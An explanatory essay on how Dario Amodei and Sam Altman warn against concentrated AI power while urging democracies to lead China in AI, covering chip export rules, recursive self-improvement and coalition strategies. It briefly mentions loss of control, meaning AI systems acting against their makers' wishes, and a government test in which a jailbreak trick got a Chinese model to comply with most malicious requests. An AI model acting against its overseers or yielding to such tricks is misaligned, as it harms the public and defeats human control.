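# Warning against concentrated AI power while urging democracies to win the AI race

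## The speakers, the terms and the apparent contradiction

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both American companies train some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both men have publicly warned that advanced AI could put too much power in too few hands. They have also urged the United States and its democratic allies to gain or keep a strong lead in AI over China and other authoritarian states, and much of that lead would come from their own companies.

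Two of Dario Amodei's statements about AI and power seem to conflict. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported a February interview in which Amodei said that power in the AI industry was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei had argued for a coalition of the United States and its allies with "predominance in powerful AI".

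Altman made both statements in a July 2024 opinion piece in the Washington Post. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quotes his fear that hostile nations would "use AI to cement and expand their power". The alternative was a global AI advanced by the United States and its allies, and Altman wrote, "There is no third option". He warns only about authoritarian governments and movements, while Amodei also warns about his own industry.

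Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with six others in 2021. Both are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable models of their time. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American champions at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens of firms in China. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports in its newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Covering Anthropic's IPO in November 2026, Fortune valued one venture firm's stake, which had cost $435 million, at $7 billion. Angelo reported that Anthropic's release of an office tool called Claude Cowork in February set off a trillion-dollar sell-off in software shares.

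### Four kinds of concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies gain control over many others without effective checks. The term "concentrated power" covers several situations that otherwise have little in common, and much of the confusion about Amodei and Altman comes from treating these situations as the same. Asking who would hold the power in each case, and over whom, helps tell the situations apart.

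One state may hold concentrated AI power over other states. Amodei argues that if a single country's military owned all the most advanced AI and no one else had anything comparable, other countries could hardly defend themselves. He compares this to a war between humans and mice. He most fears China in this role, but the argument applies to any country.

A government may also hold power over its own citizens. Repression has always needed soldiers, informers and censors, some of whom balk at their orders. AI that can watch, persuade and fight removes the need for most of these people, and with them a check on rulers. Amodei fears that even in a democracy, one person or a small group could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

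A company may hold power over the public. AI companies have no police or courts, and it would be illegal for them to build much of what a would-be dictator needs. But they have large data centers, the best knowledge of how to use their own models, and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whose opinions they could try to shape. They can also make their owners very rich. Angelo notes that Amodei has warned of personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars and the political influence that comes with them.

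Finally, a few people inside a company may control its AI and, through it, everyone the AI reaches. They may escape oversight even by the company's own staff, board and shareholders. Amodei's February remark mostly concerns this danger, since he was talking about the "randomness" by which a few people end up leading such firms. In the January essay, he doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can handle it. He suggests, among other things, that companies publicly promise not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably.

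A measure that reduces one of these can easily increase another. Suppose a democracy has five frontier AI companies and leads an authoritarian rival by six months. To extend its lead, the government moves all five companies' chips into a secret project that one firm runs for the defense ministry. The lead grows to eighteen months, and the rival can no longer bully its neighbors. But the democracy could now bully other countries itself, and its citizens, who used to choose among five suppliers, depend on one. The ministry has a system that could read every message in the country, and perhaps a dozen employees know what instructions it follows. If a later government published the model for anyone to download, the firm and the ministry would lose their exclusive control of it, but the rival would immediately have a copy too.

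### Powerful AI, self-improvement and chips

Amodei's argument is about what he calls powerful AI. By his definition, it outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment and giving people instructions, and it can work alone on one task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though possibly much further. Altman's 2024 article, as Ma presents it, is about AI in general and specifies no such level of capability.

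The definition explains why ownership matters so much. A ruler or executive who hires a million experts has to persuade them, and some will resign or talk to reporters. A million copies of an obedient model do neither. (Whether the copies would in fact be obedient is a separate problem, usually called loss of control: AI systems acting against their makers' wishes in ways people cannot stop.)

Timing matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and progress speeds up. Amodei wrote that this had already begun at Anthropic, where AI wrote much of the code, and that within one or two years AI might build its next generation by itself. He fears a "runaway advantage", in which whoever leads at that point becomes very hard to catch.

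Suppose two countries each improve their AI by one point a month, and the leader is six points, or six months, ahead. Suppose also that AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and gains two points a month for the next six months, while the follower still gains one. By the time the follower reaches the same level, the gap has grown to twelve points. The follower now also gains two points a month, so it needs six months to cover that gap. The lead is still six months, but during those months the leader's AI can do much more relative to the follower's than it could before.

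So a speed-up that both sides eventually get does not by itself produce a runaway. To produce one, the leader might use the six months to stop the follower by sabotage or coercion. That would turn its lead into a decisive advantage, one so large that others can neither resist the leader nor catch up. Or the leader might get a bigger speed-up than the follower, most obviously by having more chips to run its AI researchers on.

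Both men have called for export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or access to them abroad. Amodei thinks denying chips and chip-making tools to China may be the most important single measure available, and Altman included export rules in the program he set out in his article. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, puts recursive self-improvement at the center of the current American debate over technology controls.

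### The American lead in late 2026

American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. More recent estimates are close to that average. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, puts the American companies' lead at six to nine months. In the summer, NDTV reported, the British government's AI Security Institute judged that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put that gap at six to ten months.

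Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which The Next Web (2026) summarized, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models in March at a much smaller 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. Arena's scale works like a chess rating, with an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference means little. A gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This shows how similar the two models seem to ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about the long, difficult tasks that would decide a contest over powerful AI. Chan (2026) still saw a clear American lead on such tasks in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to Congress in April.

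Chinese companies dispute that the United States has even a short lead. Moonshot AI claimed in July that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments to counter Moonshot's claim.

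The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in models. Freedom Frequency estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, yet Chinese companies stay within months of American ones. This is the biggest difficulty for anyone who hopes to use chips to build a long lead. Chan attributes it to more efficient models, smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The smuggling is substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, more than enough to fill one of the largest American data centers.

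Anthropic wants democracies to lead by much more than seven months. In its paper on the state of the race in 2028, the favorable scenario is one in which democracies have a "commanding lead" in model intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution.

### The chip rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though the policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide under a tiered system. It would also have put controls on the weights of some models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

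For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could rent them over the internet from data centers in third countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to end this practice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule's purpose was to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how it works. Anyone exporting or passing on advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to companies whose parent is based there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies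 a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, so the rule covers data centers far smaller than those that train frontier models. Linked data centers count as one. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies there. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on weights.

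It is too early to know how the rule will affect the American lead. Chan judges that the earlier controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chip-making in the longer run. Domestic chips had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. Chips are also only part of a lead. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American-equipped data centers give Chinese models a platform for reaching users elsewhere.

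### What exactly is the objection?

Amodei and Altman contradict themselves only if they are asking for the same thing they warn against. That depends on whether they object to any dominant holder of advanced AI or only to an unaccountable one. A holder is accountable when people outside it can find out how it uses its power, and can stop or replace it.

Amodei's and Altman's statements suggest different objections. In February Amodei said he was uncomfortable with the "amount" of concentration in his industry, which sounds like an objection to dominance itself. In the January essay he asks for accountability and guardrails for everyone, even while the "good" actors gain the strength to hold off the "bad" ones, which sounds more like an objection to unchecked power. In 2024 Altman warned specifically about nations and movements that "don't share our values". That is a third test, since a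 government could share American values and still escape every check on its power.

It also matters who the holder must answer to. Suppose a coalition of democracies had AI that no other country could resist, and its courts, elections and legislatures all worked perfectly. Someone who objects to any dominant holder would still object, but someone who objects only to unaccountable power might accept the coalition. They would first have to decide whether it must answer only to its own voters or also to the billions of people outside it who would live under its power and have no vote.

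## Amodei's argument for a lead held by democracies

Amodei argued for a democratic lead in AI in five texts between October 2024 and June 2026, and Anthropic published its own version of the argument. The main recommendation hardly changed. Democracies should be ahead when powerful AI arrives, and they should keep advanced chips away from China to secure that lead. The offer to other countries did change, and so did how much Amodei trusted the democracies themselves.

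### The entente strategy

The earliest of these texts is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI might do, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but in the chapter on politics he sees no strong reason why it should favor democracy or peace. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and better surveillance and propaganda may help autocrats most of all. He therefore argues that people who want AI to favor democracy will have to fight for that outcome.

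Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organization. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. To get it, the members would secure their own supply chain, build bigger AI systems quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. They would then use their military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program in which the United States gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises to use it peacefully.

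The plan depends on a snowball effect in which each country that joins the coalition leaves those outside more isolated. Amodei hopes that eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries will be better off taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter Nonzero and thinks the strategy reckless, reasonably takes this to mean that China would get no share of the coalition's superior AI until it gave up competing.

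Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, around the time the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was arguing that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei thinks AI superiority might become a "durable advantage" for democracies and make Fukuyama's hope come true. The remaining dictatorships might then weaken from within, because democracies could provide information and AI services that autocrats lacked the technical means to block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who brought down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia.

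Amodei admits that all this would be very difficult, requiring close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and extraordinarily wise decisions about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure. But in this chapter he presents autocracies as the threat, and proposes no limits on what the coalition's own governments or companies may do with AI. In a footnote, he writes that AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. That leaves the growth of the coalition as the main reason to expect a temporary lead to last.

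### One leading power or two

In January 2025, Amodei took the argument to the incoming Trump administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece he wrote with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the new government to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". One benefit they listed was that AI could extend American military pre-eminence.

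The offer to other countries had narrowed to terms for buying chips. Countries that China might use to get around the export controls could buy American chips if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. Supporting democracy was not a condition. The largest and most critical data centers would stay in the United States and its closest partners. Amodei and Pottinger expected buyers to accept because the best Chinese chips, made by Huawei, were much weaker and China could barely make enough for itself.

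The authors argued that whoever advanced most in AI over the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains would probably build on one another. The chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, had said that the controls would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chips. The authors thought this could give the United States a head start when it mattered.

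Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost far less. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and many people decided that the chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of AI was falling perhaps fourfold each year, so DeepSeek's costs were about what one would expect. Companies put such savings into training smarter models. If a level of ability costs $100 million to reach one year and $25 million the next, a Chinese company that reaches it for $25 million has made real progress, but an American company that makes the same savings and still spends $100 million ends up with a better model. Powerful AI would need millions of chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000.

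The future therefore depended on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both countries had powerful AI. He did not expect this world to stay balanced. China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, and with its huge industrial base it might take a commanding lead in everything, even if its AI was no better. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. Because AI can help make smarter AI, these countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. This feedback loop, which Amodei had played down three months earlier, was now his main reason for thinking that a lead could last.

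In a footnote, Amodei says the aim is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. This is hard to reconcile with the entente strategy, in which countries receive those benefits in return for giving up the competition. A coalition could perhaps sell medicines to everyone and keep the chips and models for its members, but he does not make that distinction.

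Amodei also thought that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion dollars' worth, and that even a million chips might be hard to smuggle. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips amounts to very roughly 750,000 to a million chips, if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. Far more chips have therefore got past the controls than he expected, though not enough to produce the equality he feared.

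Anthropic told the Senate much the same thing in December 2025, in more nationalistic language. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, spoke of "American dominance in AI" and wanted as large a lead as possible for the United States and its allies. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, described three contests: to build the best models, to supply the rest of the world with AI, and to put AI to use at home. China had big advantages in some of the resources these contests require. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, and could build more than 200 times as many ships as the United States. It clearly lagged only in chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as China's, and companies probably made a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic's proposals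 repeatedly focus on chips because they are the one major input that is both scarce in China and under American control.

### The dangers of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his fullest account of what he fears, Amodei describes four tools that a government or other group could use to seize or keep power. The most obvious is fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, could defeat any army and then follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance. AI could break into almost any computer system, interpret everything people write or say, and list those who disagree with the government, including many who have never said so openly. The third is propaganda. A personal AI assistant that had learned about someone over years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions. Amodei sees an early sign of this in the strong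 psychological hold that today's much weaker chatbots have on some users. The last is strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. This AI strategist would make the other three tools more effective and probably invent new ones.

He then ranks the groups that might use these tools by their access to AI, the political power they start with, and any history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

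Although Amodei argues for arming democracies with AI, he ranks those with strong AI industries second among the actors who might abuse its power, behind only China. The ranking follows from his criteria, since the United States has more access to AI than anyone. Democracies have laws to stop their armies and spies from turning on the public. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these laws, and in some democracies such safeguards are already eroding. Amodei compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight off autocracies but which can also attack the body it protects.

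Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centers third. Their governments could seize the data centers and run other people's AI on them, but this would not enable them to develop better AI. Some countries, such as North Korea, are more repressive than these but have no significant AI industry. He lists AI companies fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

Amodei proposes five defenses:

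1. Sell no chips, chip-making tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. He likens such sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.
2. Give democracies AI for defense and intelligence, including for weakening autocracies from the inside. A coalition with predominance could then contain autocracies and limit their abuses as well as defend itself.
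3. Set firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, above all to their own citizens.
4. Build an international taboo against the worst uses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.
5. Watch AI companies closely, along with their ties to governments.

In 2024 Amodei had hoped to win autocracies over, but now he mainly wanted to contain them. His chapter on the seizure of power contains no bargain for countries outside the coalition and no "eternal 1991". He did go further than before in raising the possibility that autocracy will become unacceptable everywhere once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He also wrote that export controls could slow China by a few years at most, because after that it would make its own chips.

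### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the world. In the first, every company at the frontier is American, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, so their coalition grows, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. The lead also gives the United States leverage over China on trade and AI safety.

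In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get into critical systems around the world. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, good-enough models in data centers across poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence there.

The second scenario is close to today's situation with more Chinese adoption, since Anthropic says the American lead is "at least several months". The first requires a lead of about seven months to double or triple within two years. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was urging tighter controls because it thought Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

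Anthropic expects a longer lead because the gap in computing power is so wide. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study suggests that stricter controls could leave the United States with 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". This is good evidence that China is short of chips, but weaker evidence for a lead of 12 to 24 months, since a wide gap in computing power has so far produced a lead of only months. Anthropic blames distillation and loopholes in the controls. Stopping these should lengthen the lead a great deal if they explain most of China's success, but less if the skill of Chinese engineers explains more of it. Anthropic does not show how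 it arrived at its figure of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic asks the American government to close the loopholes in the chip rules, stop distillation by Chinese companies, and promote exports of American AI. It also wants a lead because it says Chinese companies are less careful, a reason that was less prominent in Amodei's earlier texts. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

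Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line. It expects a continuing struggle over who sets the rules, in which the quality of models matters most, but adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability also count. This is a more modest picture than an "eternal 1991". The paper is also narrower than Amodei's January essay, since it discusses the Chinese Communist Party at length but says almost nothing about the danger from democratic governments or AI companies.

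### The coalition of June 2026

Amodei returned to the offer to other countries a month later, in much more detail, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed a global coalition of democracies in which the advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would steadily grow. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI and against it, pooling intelligence and ensuring they had enough drones and cyberdefenses. They would coordinate their AI safety rules and help one another through job losses. They would also spread the benefits of AI faster, for example by aligning their drug approval rules so that AI-designed medicines reached patients sooner.

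Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. This is an important change from Amodei's 2024 proposal, under which a country earned its share by supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. A friendly dictator could have done that without changing anything at home. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join eventually, but if it did not, the coalition would still be in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed outside.

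He also explains why even a modest lead might matter a lot. A country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and so on. If it fought a country whose AI was three years behind, the fight might be like Marines from the Second World War against medieval swordsmen. But three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for, and Amodei does not say how the fight would go with a gap of 12 months.

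Amodei complains in the same essay that people treat AI as ordinary trade policy and want to spread American technology around the world. A month earlier, Anthropic had asked the government to promote exports of American AI. The two positions are consistent if the exports go to members and likely members of the coalition. In January, he had made the complaint about sales to China in particular.

In September, Amodei repeated his warning about a Chinese lead in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's rebuke. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but called the case for a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

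### The argument in five premises

Amodei never sets the argument out as a list. Put together from his texts, it runs as follows:

1. The development of powerful AI will not stop.
2. A leader whose AI builds better AI may become impossible to catch.
3. An autocracy in that position could make its repression permanent and spread it abroad.
4. Nuclear deterrence, countermeasures and a balance of power do not give enough protection against this.
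5. Democracies could use predominance to contain autocracies, and their citizens and institutions could keep that power within limits.

Amodei concludes that democracies should gain predominance in powerful AI, and should keep chips from China to do so. Several of his premises are only about what could happen. He argues that the stakes are too high to take the chance, so he does not need to show that a permanent dictatorship is likely. But his argument holds only if his own plan carries less risk than the alternatives.

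Amodei thinks the development of powerful AI will not stop, because the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he had said that a single law can bind all American companies, but no law binds both the United States and China, which exist in "Hobbesian international anarchy", a world without a common ruler to enforce promises. He thought treaties might still make AI 10% safer, and he wanted to pursue that improvement.

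Amodei would change his mind if someone produced truly convincing evidence that AI threatened civilization, and he told those who want a pause that finding it should be their first task. So this premise is a forecast of how governments will behave given what they now know. It is also compatible with slowing down, since Amodei thinks export controls can delay China and democracies could use some of that time to be more careful.

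**The leader may become impossible to catch.** Amodei bases this partly on the self-improvement he already sees at Anthropic. But self-improvement makes a lead permanent only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Anthropic expects the side with more chips to do so, because it can run more experiments and find better methods, which then get more out of each chip.

The premise explains both why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous and why a democratic lead might last after China learns to make its own chips. If it is false, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous, and a democratic lead would last only a few years. Democracies would have to achieve whatever they wanted from it in that time.

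**An autocracy could make repression permanent and spread it.** With the tools Amodei describes, a dictator would no longer need people who might refuse orders, and the dictator's subjects would have no powerful AI to resist with. The evidence that China uses AI for repression today is strong. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and to China's sales of such technology to other autocrats. It also says the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The claim that such repression could last forever is an extrapolation, because every government so far has needed many people to carry out its orders.

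**Amodei does not want democracies to rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attacker with powerful AI.** He argues that the AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. An attacker might also bet that a government would hesitate to start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones, or might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, leaving it no clear moment to strike back. Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible, but he wants democracies to make their nuclear forces more secure in any case.

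Countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones and AI to fight hackers, would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so in Amodei's view the question becomes whether there can be a balance of power. In the interview with Schneider, he had spoken of the need to achieve one between 2026 and 2030. A year later he gave two reasons why it would not be enough. One side might pull far ahead, and even a stable balance could leave the world divided as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power unable to conquer the others but able to oppress its own people.

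These reasons support different policies. If the worry is that one side will pull ahead, democracies need enough AI to ensure they don't fall behind. The Orwell scenario is about people in China and other autocracies. A balance of power would protect them from invasion but not from their own governments. Helping them requires the ability to pressure those governments over what they do at home. This is why Amodei wants democracies to predominate and describes the purpose as limiting repression as well as defending the coalition.

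**Democracies could contain autocracies and stay within limits.** Amodei argues that democracies could contain autocracies through military superiority, the denial of chips and, in his texts of 2024 and June 2026, the appeal of joining the coalition. To keep democracies within limits, he starts from the protections they already have. For the United States, he cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for policing. He would add a rule that democracies may use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

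But Amodei also says that existing laws may not cover what AI makes possible. Recording every conversation in public places would probably not violate the American constitution, and AI could now use the recordings to identify people's loyalties. He asks for new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment. In June he also proposed that courts or a legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the government should not be able to buy Americans' personal data in bulk for analysis. His case for trusting democracies with predominance depends on their adopting such limits before they gain it.

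## Altman's argument for AI led by the United States

Altman made his argument for AI led by the United States in a short newspaper article in July 2024 and has since revised it in speeches, interviews and posts. OpenAI's policy staff turned it into requests to governments. His position is less systematic than the one Amodei set out in long essays, and it has changed more. In 2024 Altman treated American leadership as the way to stop authoritarian states from using AI to entrench their power. By September 2026 he was warning that any single country could gain too much power, and he did not exempt the United States.

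### The choice between two visions

Altman's Washington Post article contrasted a democratic vision of AI, in which the United States and its allies lead and share the technology widely, with an authoritarian one, in which the leaders use it to strengthen their own hold on power. The United States was ahead, but Altman expected authoritarian governments to spend enormous amounts to overtake it. Ma reports that Altman illustrated their ambition with Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030.

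Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* quotes Altman on what he thought would happen if authoritarian states took the lead in AI. They would keep a close hold on its benefits in science, health and education. They would force American and other companies to hand over user data. They would also find new ways to spy on their own citizens, or build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

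Some of these predictions do not depend on a lead in AI. A government can spy on its citizens with AI that is a year behind the best. Good models would not be enough to force American companies to hand over data, since a government would also need leverage over them, such as control of a market they depend on. The prediction about hoarding has been the least accurate so far. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released leading Chinese models for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of their best models. Altman could reply that Beijing allows this only for now and would stop it once a model became powerful enough to matter.

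In an interview with Axios the day before the article appeared, Altman said that the democratic world had to "win here" and that Washington was not taking AI seriously enough. He wanted state governments to do more too, by speeding up data centers and the power, water and manufacturing they depend on.

### The four requests

Altman's first request was for American AI companies to develop better defenses against hackers trying to steal model weights and training data, with government help to do it quickly. Such a partnership leaves open how the two would divide the cost. The companies would protect their most valuable property, and the country would benefit because a rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, found it ironic that Altman worried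 about thieves taking training data from OpenAI, but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it.

The second was for policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centers and power plants. Altman argued that laying fiber-optic cable early had kept the United States at the center of the digital economy for decades, and that building AI infrastructure early would do the same. OpenAI later said public help might mean tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund, and government promises to buy computing power. Taxpayers would therefore carry part of the risk. American companies would get the computing power first, and the public would benefit if the companies used it to make AI cheaper or more widely available.

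Altman's third request, which he called commercial diplomacy, was for the US government to clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules, and to decide which chips, training data and code could go into data centers abroad. Many countries were already racing to build these data centers, so they would bear much of the cost. Altman also suggested an investment fund to help countries that followed democratic rules for AI. Of the four requests, only commercial diplomacy would directly give other countries more computing power, and the United States would set the terms.

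Altman's last request was for new institutions to set global norms, and he offered two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the American government set up in 1998, coordinates the internet's system of addresses. It has no inspectors, and it worked under an American government contract until 2016. An AI body modeled on ICANN could start out American and become international. One modeled on the IAEA would need China's cooperation from the beginning, because otherwise it could not check the country that worried Altman most. Whoever designed either body would gain influence over everyone else's AI, though the body would not make anyone's AI more capable.

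The political analyst Scott Bade told GZERO Media that Altman wanted the government to treat the AI industry as a national champion. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for binding safety laws, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls. But the director said that Altman's article did not address the full problem, and called on Congress to act more decisively.

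### Leadership first in 2025

OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), turned these ideas into detailed proposals for the Trump administration in March 2025. He began by quoting Trump's policy of sustaining "America's global dominance". He warned that DeepSeek's R1 model showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

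Lehane defined democratic AI by three principles. There should be a free market with fair competition. Developers and users should be free to direct AI as they see fit, within common safety standards. And governments should not use AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states. Taken literally, the last principle would restrain the United States as well as China. It would also rule out part of Amodei's entente strategy, which uses military superiority as a threat. But Lehane proposed no way to enforce the principle on the American government. His recommendations would instead speed up federal agencies' use of AI through faster security approvals, temporary waivers, and custom models trained on classified data.

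For other countries, Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule but move more countries into the top one:

- **Tier I** would contain American allies and other countries that committed to democratic AI principles and were unlikely to let chips leak. They would face no cap on the computing power they could buy.
- **Tier II** would contain only countries that had failed to keep chips or other American technology from reaching Tier III. They would face stricter security rules and could earn promotion.
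- **Tier III** would contain China and a small group of countries aligned with it, which would get no access.

A gap in the scheme could let a dictatorship into Tier I. If the country had never let a chip leak, it would not belong in Tier II, and if it was not close to China, it would not belong in Tier III. It could then reach Tier I by promising to use AI in ways that promoted its citizens' freedom. Lehane said openly that he was applying a "commercial growth lens" to spread American AI as widely as possible.

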